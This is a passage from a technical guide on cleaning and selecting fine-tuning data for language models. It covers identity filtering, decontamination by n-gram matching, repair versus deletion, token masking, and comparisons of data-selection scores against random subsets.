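Responses in which the teacher names itself are more common. A student trained on "I am ChatGPT, and my knowledge ends in September 2021" will repeat both claims, which will be false for the student. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) removed examples with keywords such as "OpenAI", along with responses that gave information about models or their developers. *Apertus* (2025) describes the same approach for a fully open Swiss family of 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Its keyword list includes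 "AI2" and "Allen Institute" because Apertus reuses Ai2's datasets, and self-descriptions that were correct for Ai2's models would be false for Apertus.

Deleting examples that give a model the wrong name doesn't teach it its own, so developers also add examples that do. The Tülu 3 developers hand-wrote responses to 24 questions about the model and included each ten times. Dolci Think has 290 examples about Olmo's identity. Ai2 still found more examples with the wrong identity after training the 7-billion-parameter model, and filtered the data again before training the 32-billion-parameter one. This second pass and a filter for irrelevant prompts removed another 14,552 examples, or 0.6%.

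### Answers that fail a check

A program can check some responses for correctness. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Comparing the two as strings would reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so Ai2's verifier for reinforcement learning uses SymPy, a Python algebra library, to test whether two expressions are equal.

For code, the program runs the response against test cases. Ai2 had GPT-4.1 write the tests for its Python data, so the tests may also contain errors. In a related set for reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 wrote both a solution and the tests. Ai2 ran the solution on the tests, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and discarded the tests it failed. This catches stray mistakes in the tests, but it can't catch errors that arise when GPT-4.1 misreads the problem the same way in both the solution and the tests.

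Format constraints are the easiest to check, because a few lines of code can count paragraphs or look for a forbidden word. Examples with precise instructions also had the largest unexplained drop in the table above, from 286,003 to 135,851. The filters with published figures removed less than 2% of the examples, so nearly all the other missing examples presumably failed a constraint. If so, QwQ-32B broke at least one checkable instruction about half the time.

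Guha and colleagues found no benefit from filtering reasoning traces for correctness (see the previous section). The two findings are compatible because a long solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps, while a four-paragraph response to a request for exactly three teaches the student model to ignore such requests.

### Decontamination

Decontamination removes training examples that overlap with the questions used to evaluate the model, even if the examples are otherwise good. Most programs look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Lambert and colleagues also tried matching whole strings and comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and found n-gram matching the most useful.

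They count a token in a test question as matched if it lies inside an 8-gram that also occurs in the training prompt. The question overlaps with that prompt if more than half of the question's tokens are matched. They compare only prompts because developers often regenerate the responses.

This invented example counts words instead of tokens for simplicity. The test question has 26 words: "A ferry leaves the harbour every 40 minutes from six in the morning until ten at night. How many times does it leave in one day?" A training prompt reads: "A ferry leaves the harbour every 30 minutes from six in the morning until ten at night. How many times does it leave in one week?"

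The first six words match, but six words are too few for an 8-gram, so they don't count. The 18 words after the changed number, from "minutes" to "one", also match, so each lies inside a shared 8-gram. The overlap is 18/26, or 69%, which is above the threshold, so the program flags the prompt.

Olmo 3 and Apertus use variants of the rule. For Olmo 3, Ai2 counts 8-grams instead of tokens. The ferry question contains 19 8-grams and shares 11 of them, or 58%, with the training prompt, which is again above the 50% threshold. The Apertus developers use a shared 8-gram only to pick out candidates. They then find all the matching stretches, ignore those shorter than five tokens, and flag the prompt if the rest add up to more than half of the test question. Under this rule, the first six words of the ferry question count again, so 24 of its 26 tokens match.

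The three rules come apart when the training prompt changes further:

| Training prompt | Tülu 3 rule | Olmo 3 rule | Apertus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed, "week" for "day" | 69%, delete | 58%, delete | 92%, delete |
| All three numbers changed, "week" for "day" | 38%, keep | 16%, keep | 62%, delete |
| Reworded throughout | 0%, keep | 0%, keep | 0%, keep |

The last row represents a paraphrase such as "Between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. a boat sets off from the port once every 40 minutes. What is the number of daily departures?" It has the same answer as the test question, 25, but all three rules keep it because the two share no run of eight words. The rules delete the first prompt, even though its answer is different. N-gram matching detects only copied wording, so it can miss a copied problem that has been reworded.

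Embeddings should help detect paraphrases, but Lambert and colleagues found it hard to tell a real paraphrase from a different question on the same subject, since two unrelated ferry problems also have similar embeddings. A language model can distinguish them when it sees both questions, but this takes many more model calls. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that OpenThoughts and OpenMathReasoning removed similar questions using language model comparisons or n-gram matching.

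The Apertus developers found hundreds of translated test problems in their training data. One was an English prompt to simplify a fraction, which appeared in Urdu among the test questions. The match score was 0.62 because the formula, which is the same in both languages, made up most of the prompt. A word problem translated into Urdu would have been missed because it shares little text with the English version.

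Lambert and colleagues treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any one test, which for HumanEval means at least four of its 164 problems. They dropped every dataset contaminated with a test reserved for final evaluation. If the overlap was with a test used during development, they dropped the whole dataset when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching examples. NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics solutions with code, lost 11.3% of its examples because of overlap with MATH. WildChat lost 5.4% because of overlap with the safety tests, and Evol CodeAlpaca lost 3.5% because of overlap with HumanEval.

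False alarms are common too. Stock phrases like "which of the following statements is correct" can fill most or all of an 8-gram, and so can short formulas, because many of their tokens are single characters. Ai2 added exceptions for both.

Ai2 wrote a more elaborate program, decon, for the mid-training data. It samples n-grams from a training document, and when one matches a test question, it extends the match in both directions until it finds too many mismatches. The match's score is the total weight of the shared n-grams divided by the total weight of all n-grams in the question. N-grams that appear in few test questions have more weight, so stock phrases add little to the score. If the test also has an answer and a source passage, decon scores them separately and by default gives the question 70% of the weight, the answer 20% and the passage 10%. The first version missed copies of two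 reading tests, SQuAD v2 and DROP. DROP was a problem because its questions are short and come with long passages. Much of the leaked material consisted of entire test sets that older collections such as Flan had reformatted with templates.

The section on measurement covers how much leaked questions raise a score. For Apertus, decontaminating the Tülu 3 mixture hardly changed the results.

### How far to trust a filter

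Some faults have no pattern that a script can match, so developers use a language model to find them, and someone then has to check the model's labels. The Apertus developers used Qwen3-32B to separate ideologically controversial prompts from the rest before preference tuning. Volunteers first labelled a sample, and the developers used those labels to choose and calibrate the classifier before it labelled the full dataset (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). The developers were sorting prompts rather than deleting them, but the same method can be used to check a model that selects records for deletion.

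The best combination of model and instructions agreed with 73% of 800 human labels. The volunteers often disagreed among themselves. They were unanimous on only 52% of the items, two volunteers agreed with each other 66% of the time, and the average majority was 83%. The classifier did worse than the majority figure, but much of the shortfall arises because people answer the question differently.

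Rare faults are harder to filter out without losing good records. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 records are faulty, and that a detector finds 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 1,800 faulty records and 4,900 good ones, so deleting everything flagged would remove almost three good records for each faulty one. Reading a hundred flagged records takes about an hour and is the only way to find out whether a filter is flagging mostly good records.

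### Repair as a procedure

Repair, like deletion, starts when a check fails or a reader notices a problem. The developer first looks for the cause. One wrong record may be an accident, but fifty with the same error usually come from a fault in the code or in the instructions to the teacher model, which correcting individual records would not fix. The developer then edits the record, has a model write a new response, or changes the label, and runs the same check again. After retraining the model, the developer tests the behaviour that the fault was thought to have damaged.

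For example, a prompt asks for the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the response is "5". A program that computes medians flags it. The teacher took the fourth value instead of averaging the middle two. Editing the response to "4.5" makes it pass the check. If dozens of such records fail, it makes more sense to have a stronger teacher regenerate them all.

Alpaca's data had many errors of this kind. Soon after its release, volunteers began correcting the examples in a public repository. They filled in empty answers, fixed wrong sums, and dealt with examples in which the teacher had made up the contents of a web page it could not open. Developers soon fine-tuned on the cleaned version instead of the original. The volunteers had to read many examples by hand, which is feasible for a dataset of 52,000 short examples but not for one of two million long ones.

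For UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind Zephyr, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score. In late 2023, the data company Argilla sorted the responses by score and found that many with the top score of 10 were terrible. GPT-4's critiques of them were also negative. Apparently a processing error had turned scores of 1 into 10. Argilla ignored the overall score and ranked the responses by the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It then trained its Notus model on the new preference pairs, starting from Zephyr's SFT model.

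Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while Zephyr scored 90.6% and 7.34. The repair therefore made almost no measurable difference, perhaps because the faulty scores affected only roughly 2,000 of more than 250,000 responses, which may be too few to affect DPO much. It was still worth doing, because anyone who later selected only the top-scored responses would otherwise have collected the worst ones.

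A bug in SmolLM3's processing code deleted the system message from every training sample. The developers at Hugging Face noticed that an early fine-tuned version ignored the system message when they chatted with it. Automated tests had shown nothing wrong with its instruction following, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blogger's account of the project. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) adds that the lost field was the one for custom instructions. The damage was worst in SystemChats, which made up almost two thirds of the examples in the trial mixture. Its system messages tell the assistant which character to play, so without them the assistant takes on a character for no visible reason.

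Fixing the code did not change the benchmark scores. None of the tests used a system message in a way that mattered, so the scores could not reflect the fault or the repair. Likewise, if scores stay flat after any filter is used to clean a dataset, the faulty records may have been harmless, or the tests may not measure what those records damaged.

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) combines relabelling with regeneration. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to pick the right tools for a request. The original labels came from recorded solutions in ToolBench and included tools that the requests didn't call for. A script first kept every label whose tool description shared a content word with the request. A teacher model then checked the rest and kept those where the request contained a synonym or paraphrase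 of the tool's function.

The teacher also wrote the reasoning for each example. It had seen the correct tools while breaking the request into steps, so its notes from that stage would have revealed the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore had it write new reasoning without those notes. If the reasoning for a tool choice named a tool that wasn't among the candidates or mentioned a candidate's number in the list, a validation script sent it back for another attempt.

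After SFT, all three models chose exactly the right set of tools for more than 30% of the requests, and the largest did so for 36.2%. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on the uncleaned labels, so it's hard to say how much the cleaning contributed. They also used the cleaned labels for the test set, so if the filter wrongly dropped a tool that a request needs, a model scores better by leaving it out.

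### Rewriting responses

Developers can also have a model rewrite every response in a dataset, including those that pass all the checks. Ai2 tried nine ways of rewriting OpenMathReasoning, a set of mathematics solutions, for Olmo 3's mid-training. In the best version, GPT-4.1 improved the clarity, flow and formatting but kept all of the original reasoning. In a short training run on 850 million tokens of this version and an equal amount of web text, the MATH score rose by 5.5 points and the score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, rose by 8.4. These gains reflect the whole dataset, so the original solutions might have produced much of the improvement without any rewriting. The comparison among the nine versions is more useful for planning a rewrite, and it suggests keeping the content unchanged.

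Some records can be rewritten without a model. The Apertus developers used a script to remove the LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer, which looks odd in a conversation. They also extracted the Python code from 63,000 mathematics solutions and turned it into tool calls with results. Ai2, by contrast, used GPT-5 to shorten the web pages that its search agents had fetched, because whole pages would have taken up most of each example.

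Earlier papers reported larger gains, but on weaker data. ReAlign, from early 2024, rewrote responses into a set format for each type of task. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the rewritten data raised its GSM8K score from 46.8% to 56.6%. CoachLM, from late 2023, trained a model on human experts' corrections, then used it to revise the rest of an Alpaca-style dataset. The share of examples rated high quality rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. Data like Alpaca's had far more to fix than responses from a current teacher model do, so a developer today should expect smaller gains.

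### Cleaning part of a response

A response may be good except for one sentence. In a conversation, the natural place to cut is between turns. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese open model, describes judging the two turns of each synthetic conversation separately and keeping the first if only the second failed.

Token-level cleaning leaves the text as it is and excludes the faulty tokens from the training loss, as loss masking does with the user's turns. *DataShield* (2026), a method for finding risky fine-tuning data, splits each response at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks so that several models can score the same pieces of text, even though each model divides text into tokens differently. When training begins, a program finds the student's tokens that overlap with the selected pieces and leaves them out of the loss.

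The model still reads a masked sentence, so it may still learn something from it. *DataShield* concerns fine-tuning, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares masking alone with also replacing the masked tokens with a placeholder in pretraining data. The placeholder prevents the model from learning about the masked tokens but leaves gaps in the text, while masking alone preserves coherent context for the tokens that follow. On medical text, filtering tokens removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents.

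Other methods choose tokens by how useful they are. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) treats a token as noise unless it matters for the reasoning that follows, is new to the base model, and relates to the task. *Winning the Pruning Gamble* (2025) first sorts whole examples by how wrong and how uncertain the model is about them. In examples where the model is confidently wrong, it masks some of the tokens, ranking each by how surprising it is to the model and averaging in its neighbours' scores so that a rare but important word isn't judged by its own score alone. It keeps difficult but reliable examples whole.

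*Winning the Pruning Gamble* reports that SmolLM2-1.7B did 38% better on average with 12.5% of the data than with all of it. This is a relative gain, which looks large when a small model starts from low scores. It also comes from both selecting examples, which the next section covers, and masking tokens, so it is weak evidence for masking alone.

Ai2 used a simple token filter to keep chat style out of one of its measurements. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on a small part of a chat dataset and compared the probability of every token before and after. The tokens whose probability rose most mainly reflected format and manner, and Ai2 masked those whose increase exceeded a threshold. The same comparison could also detect a teacher's verbal habits in SFT data with little compute.

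Masking suits faults confined to one part of a response, such as "As an AI language model" at the start of an otherwise useful answer. It does little for a wrong step in a calculation. If the fourth line of a solution says that 12 × 7 is 86, masking that line still leaves the model training on later lines that use 86.

### Choosing between repair and deletion

Deletion is the right default when examples are plentiful. The Apertus mixture has 883,513 question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia, and removing a thousand of them would make little difference. But it has only 6,179 examples in Swiss German dialects and 226 on the project's charter of values, and a filter with a few false positives can remove a good part of what the model has to learn from in these smaller sets.

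Deleting a whole source of training data can weaken a skill. The Apertus developers removed parts of Tülu 3 because they could not accept the licences, not because of quality. The score on a strict version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, then fell from 0.513 to 0.253, while mathematics and code scores held steady or rose slightly. On a more lenient version, the score fell less, from 0.538 to 0.391. The model probably lost practice in giving its answer in the expected form, along with whatever else the deleted parts had taught it.

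Repair is also better than deletion when the prompt is good and only the response is bad. Real users' questions are hard to replace, but a new response costs a fraction of a cent. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and used GPT-4o to replace responses from weaker models. Regeneration also does less harm than deletion when the detector is poor. If the detector flags a good record by mistake, the user's question stays in the mixture and one decent response replaces another.

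A replacement response from a strong teacher model may contain new errors, which are harder to spot because they are fluently written. Rerunning the original check will catch only the kind of fault it was designed to find. Adding a different kind of check helps, as does comparing a sample of the old and new responses side by side.

Regeneration also makes a dataset more uniform. QwQ-32B wrote about 1.77 million of the 2.27 million responses in Dolci Think (78%), so the student model can pick up its loops, lapses into Chinese and turns of phrase. Filters only remove habits that someone has thought to look for, and they may not be enough even for those, as a later section shows with an experiment that stripped bold type from training data. For a general chat model, it seems sensible to edit lightly where that is enough and to divide the regeneration among two or three teachers.

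## Scoring examples and training on a subset

The examples left after cleaning are not equally useful. Many demonstrate a skill that the base model already has. A developer can score every example and train only on the highest-scoring few percent. This shortens training, and several well-known results from 2023 and 2024 suggested that it also makes a better model. Later studies with larger pools of examples often found that training on a random subset of the same size worked about as well.

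The idea that less data could be better took hold in May 2023 with LIMA, a project at Meta. LIMA fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 prompts with careful responses, most of them from online forums and the rest written by hand. In human comparisons, this model beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that SFT mainly teaches it a style of response.

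LIMA is weaker evidence for scoring than its fame suggests. People chose or wrote its 1,000 examples, so the experiment didn't test whether a program could find 1,000 equally good ones in a large pool. It also compared careful human writing with a dataset full of errors. Finally, LIMA trained a 65-billion-parameter model, which has far more knowledge to draw on than a small one.

### How the scores work

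The most direct way to score examples is to have an LLM rate them. AlpaGasus (July 2023) used ChatGPT to rate each of the 52,000 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. The model trained on these beat one trained on the full set. This method requires one call to a large model per example. It also rates each example separately, so a thousand nearly identical questions about capital cities can all get a 5.

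Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), from August 2023, measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. The less probable the model finds the response's tokens, the higher the loss. A program computes the average loss twice and divides:

IFD = loss on the response with the prompt ÷ loss on the response without it

If the loss on a response is 1.2 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. The prompt has removed 40% of the loss, so the model can already predict this response fairly well from the prompt. If the losses are 1.9 and 2.0, the IFD is 0.95. The prompt barely helps, and the method keeps such examples because the model should learn the most from them. A ratio above 1 suggests that the response doesn't belong to the prompt, so the method drops those examples. However, a wrong answer is also hard to predict from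 the question, so a high IFD can come from either an error or a difficult but correct response.

To compute IFD, a developer first fine-tunes a warm-up model on a small seed set, then runs it over each example twice (*MADS*, 2026). A variant called Superfiltering replaces the warm-up model with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose rankings were close to those of much larger models.

Deita, from December 2023, scores each example by multiplying a rating of the prompt's complexity by a rating of the response's quality, then applies a diversity rule. The ratings come from two models trained to imitate ChatGPT's ratings of some examples. Suppose example A scores 5 × 4 = 20, B scores 4.5 × 4 = 18 and C scores 3 × 5 = 15. The program takes A first. It skips B because the embeddings of A and B are almost the same, then takes C because nothing like it is in the subset yet.

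Response length is the easiest score to compute, since a program only has to count tokens. In early 2024, *Long Is More for Alignment* reported that the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca made a better training set than LIMA or AlpaGasus. The comparison relied on LLM judges, which tend to favour long responses, so part of the gain may come from this bias. The same bias will inflate the results of any other score that favours long responses.

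None of these scores depends on what the finished model is for. LESS, also from early 2024, starts from a few examples of a target task and looks for training examples that would help with it. It uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights against it. To a first approximation, one plain training step on an example lowers the target loss by

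learning rate × (example's gradient · target's gradient)

where the dot stands for the dot product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also helps with the target task. LESS first trains LoRA matrices on a random part of the pool. It then computes every example's gradient at several checkpoints, compresses the gradients and ranks the examples by similarity to the target.

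In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced gradients with the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Their method, RDS+, averages the last layer's states over the whole example. Later tokens get more weight because their states reflect more of the text. In a four-token text, the weights would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. RDS+ compares this average with that of each target example, then cycles through the target examples, each time selecting the closest training example not yet chosen.

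Taking turns matters when there are several target tasks. Examples were generally more similar to GSM8K problems than to AlpacaEval prompts, so ranking them by average similarity over tasks filled the subset with mathematics. With 326,000 examples, ranking by the average instead of taking turns lowered the final score from 50.9 to 47.9.

### Random choice as the baseline

A score is only useful if it beats picking examples at random. Ivison and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They collected the full source datasets behind Tülu 2, Ai2's earlier recipe, for a total of 5.8 million examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on subsets chosen in different ways, with two passes over each, and averaged the results on seven tests. In the table, "balanced" random choice draws equally from each source dataset. For methods that use a target, the researchers chose a separate subset for each test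 in the first two columns and one subset for all seven tests in the last.

| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
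| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD did worse than random choice in all three settings, and its score fell when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million. A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more odd ones with extreme scores, and a method that takes only the top 10,000 will include those. The 326,000 IFD examples produced the best AlpacaEval score of any of these methods, 57.4, but the model scored 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 after balanced random choice. SQuAD compares the response with a reference of a few words, so a model that has learned to write paragraphs scores badly even when it's right.

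RDS+ scored highest throughout, but it had an advantage because its target examples came from the same tests that Ivison and colleagues used for scoring. When they used WildChat prompts as the target instead, the average was 47.8, about the same as balanced random choice. With prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it was 50.4. But when they repeated the Arena Hard experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and the source datasets of Tülu 3, the average was 67.3, far below the 74.7 from balanced random choice and the 76.1 from RDS+ with the tests' own examples. Similarity to a target works well when the developer knows exactly what the target is, but developers of general chat models rarely do.

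The random subsets of the Tülu 3 sources also beat Ai2's own Tülu 3 mixture, which scored 73.3. The comparison puts the official mixture at a disadvantage, because that mixture includes a lot of data for safety and precise instruction following, and none of the seven tests measures either.

Two studies from 2024 raised doubts about whether selection methods beat random choice. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used a range of published methods to choose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5 or WildChat, then compared each with five random draws. No method consistently beat the random average by more than 1%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Chasing Random* (2024) varied the datasets, subset sizes and tests, and found that a method that won in one setup often lost to random choice in another.

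The latest large comparison has results more favorable to scoring. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, used seven existing selection methods and one of their own to each choose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3. They trained for three passes over each subset, then averaged the results on two groups of tests with equal weight: six with checkable answers and three scored by an LLM judge. MIG, in the table, is a 2025 method that uses a language model to tag every example by subject, then picks highly rated examples that cover many tags.

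| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| 50,000 by Deita | 44.1 | 55.2 | 57.7 | 50.2 |
| 50,000 by IFD | 44.3 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 51.3 |
| 50,000 by MIG | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| 50,000 by H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 51.8 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 53.6 |

IFD beat random choice on all four models this time, and Deita roughly tied with it. But much of the gain came from the judged tests. On the six checkable tests, random choice with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.6, more than any of the eight selection methods, and the full dataset reached 70.4. The full dataset also did best on those six tests with Qwen3-4B. Selection scores help a developer who wants responses that a judge will like. For mathematics and code, the evidence that they beat a random subset is weak, and leaving out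 95% of the data can noticeably hurt performance.

Some papers report that a selected subset beats the full dataset and treat this as proof that the score works. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, found that models trained on a selected tenth of their data beat models trained on all of it on nearly every test. It also found that IFD did better than Deita on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, so which skill improves depends partly on the choice of score.

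A random subset can beat the full dataset too. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) drew 10,000 random examples from each of three pools of 52,000 to 100,000 and averaged five runs. The random subset beat the whole pool by 0.7 to 2.7 points on all three pools with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but lost by 1.1 to 1.6 points on all three with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models had already been post-trained. A plausible explanation for the subset's wins is that more training on old, mediocre data pulls a good chat model further from where it started, in which case any small subset would do less harm.

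Selecting examples by similarity has clearer support when there is a definite target. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.6 on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, after training on a subset of worked reasoning examples chosen by LESS, compared with 51.4 for a random subset and 47.5 for the whole pool. On MMLU, LESS beat random selection by under one point.

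### What selection costs

Selecting a subset saves computation only if scoring the examples takes less computation than the training it replaces. Ivison and colleagues used the common rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. By their formulas, scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third as much computation as training on it for two passes. LESS takes one and a half times as much as those two passes because it computes gradients at three checkpoints. Running LESS over the whole pool of 5.8 million examples would therefore take more computation than training on the pool, so they left it out.

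Using their formulas and training settings gives these comparisons:

| Method | Pool | Selected | Training steps | Selection cost ÷ training cost | Points above balanced random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 200,000 | 10,000 | 156 | 30 | 2.0 |
| RDS+ | 200,000 | 10,000 | 156 | 7 | 4.2 |
| RDS+ | 5.8 million | 10,000 | 156 | 194 | 9.4 |
| RDS+ | 5.8 million | 326,000 | 5,094 | 6 | 3.4 |

Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes as much computation as training on nearly 2 million random ones. RDS+ gave a better model than random selection for the same total computation only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. It then matched training on the full pool (50.9 against 50.8) with about 40% of the computation. This is the opposite of the usual advice. The papers that made selection popular chose a few thousand examples from small pools, where there was little training time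 to save.

The compute spent on scoring is easier to justify when a developer can reuse the scores. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports about 304 GPU-hours for the warm-up model, 48 for the gradients and 32 for the final fine-tuning. Once the gradients are stored, choosing a new subset for a different target takes less than an hour. A laboratory that builds one subset will therefore spend more compute than it saves, but one that builds twenty from the same pool may well save compute overall.

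A smaller model can also do the scoring. When Ivison and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to choose data for eight models, the models averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 using data chosen by Llama 2 7B and 62.4 using data chosen by Llama 2 70B. Memory may still be an obstacle. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) found that RDS+ holds the data for the pool and the target in memory at once, which often takes more memory than a standard cloud machine has. The paper splits the pool across GPUs to address this. It also found that increasing a random subset from 70,000 to 100,000 examples, out of a pool of 2 million, barely changed the score, from 82.58 to 82.55.

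Methods that use a language model to tag every example are slower. On the Tülu 3 mixture, Cui and colleagues found that MIG took 36.6 hours on one GPU, including 28.5 for tagging. Deita took 11.6 hours and their own method took 7.4, more than half of which was spent rating quality with Deita's scoring model.

### Methods from 2026

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, looked for examples that a model learns quickly and reliably. They attached five separate sets of LoRA matrices to GPT-2 and trained all five on the whole pool for two epochs (passes over the data). For each example, they recorded the size of the gradient in each epoch. The score is

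(G₁ − G₂) / G₁ × 1 / V₂

where G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes in the two epochs, and V₂ is the variance among the five copies in the second. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose an example's average falls from 4 to 1, and the variance is 0.5. Its score is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If the average falls just as far but the copies disagree, with a variance of 3, the score is only 0.25. An example with a wrong label might look like this, because each copy fits the error in its own way.

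Yuan and colleagues used the score to choose 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca or of a version with GPT-4's responses, and fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their subsets did at least as well as both random choice and Superfiltering in 19 of 24 comparisons scored by LLM judges. Five people then compared the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 10% of the data with those trained on all of it. For Alpaca, they preferred the subset model on 44 prompts and the full-data model on 37. For the GPT-4 version, the counts were 49 and 43. With 100 prompts each, these margins could easily be due to chance. Alpaca is also an easy test for a filter because so much of it is faulty. The method should be tried on a cleaner, larger pool before anyone relies on it.

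*Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, selects examples during training. At each step, it draws four times as many candidates as the batch can hold and compares their gradients with the gradient of a few target examples. It picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the target's, subtracts that gradient from the target's, and looks for the candidate that best matches the remainder.

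An invented case with two model parameters shows why the subtraction helps. The target gradient is (1, 1), and the candidates are A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.15) and C = (0.1, 0.8). Their dot products with the target are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, so ranking alone would select A and B, which are nearly the same. Subtracting A from the target leaves (0.1, 0.9). The program then selects C, which now scores 0.73 to B's 0.215. In the second stage, it finds the example weights that bring the combined gradient closest to the target, here about 0.99 for A and 1.13 for C. These weights can't be negative, and when Wang and colleagues removed that limit, training diverged within a few hundred steps. They also adjust the target gradient for Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each parameter's update by its history. Without that adjustment, the weighting stage made results worse.

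They tested the method on small open-weight models. Trained on 5% of roughly 270,000 examples, Llama-3.2-1B scored 48.7 on TyDiQA, compared with 46.9 for a version of LESS adapted to the same setting and 38.7 for full-data training. The runs varied by 2.7 points, more than the 1.8-point lead over LESS. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25, the method raised the same model from 28.1 to 30.9. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 45.9 to 46.2, slightly below the full-data result of 46.6. The main results don't include a random 5% subset, which is a weakness because random subsets often beat the full data elsewhere.

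Small models can also replace the expensive LLM judge. They do badly when asked directly for a rating, but their hidden states may still contain the information needed to predict one. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and factual accuracy. They ran the same evaluation prompts through small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states, to predict DeepSeek's ratings. The probes typically needed fewer than 100 examples for each rating level. They predicted the exact rating only moderately well, with F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 50–60%, but were much better at separating good solutions (4 or 5) from the rest, with scores of 80–90%.

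Li and colleagues then ranked training examples by the probe's ratings and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on growing shares of them. The results were close to those from DeepSeek-V3's own ratings and mostly better than those from random selection. As the share grew, the fine-tuned model's scores tended to rise, dip when poorly rated examples were added, then rise again once the training set was large. These experiments covered only reasoning problems, so it is unclear whether a probe can rate everyday conversation, where quality is more a matter of taste. For a first rough filter, this seems to offer the best trade-off between quality and compute among the new methods, because after a small set of ratings from a large model, each further example only has to be processed by a small one.

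Other methods describe examples by what they contain. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active features from among thousands. People can often match a feature to a recognizable subject or style. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) scored how prominent each feature was across a dataset by multiplying its average strength by its weight in the reconstruction, then dividing by a measure of how erratically its strength varied. They kept the top four features, added a fifth at random, and selected the 100 examples that expressed these five most strongly.

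The results are mixed. Qwen3-8B trained on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by the new method won 13.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, ahead of 12.0% for random choice and 12.2% for the full dataset, but two existing methods reached 14.8% and 15.6%. On a set of standard benchmarks, the full dataset scored 42.6 and the new method 41.2. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues, the new method had the highest AlpacaEval score, but it won only 0.95% of 300 comparisons, or about three. In the same setup, 100 random examples beat all three selection methods on the benchmarks. The top four features were the same for both datasets, which suggests that they capture something common to all chat data and are of little use for judging which examples are better.

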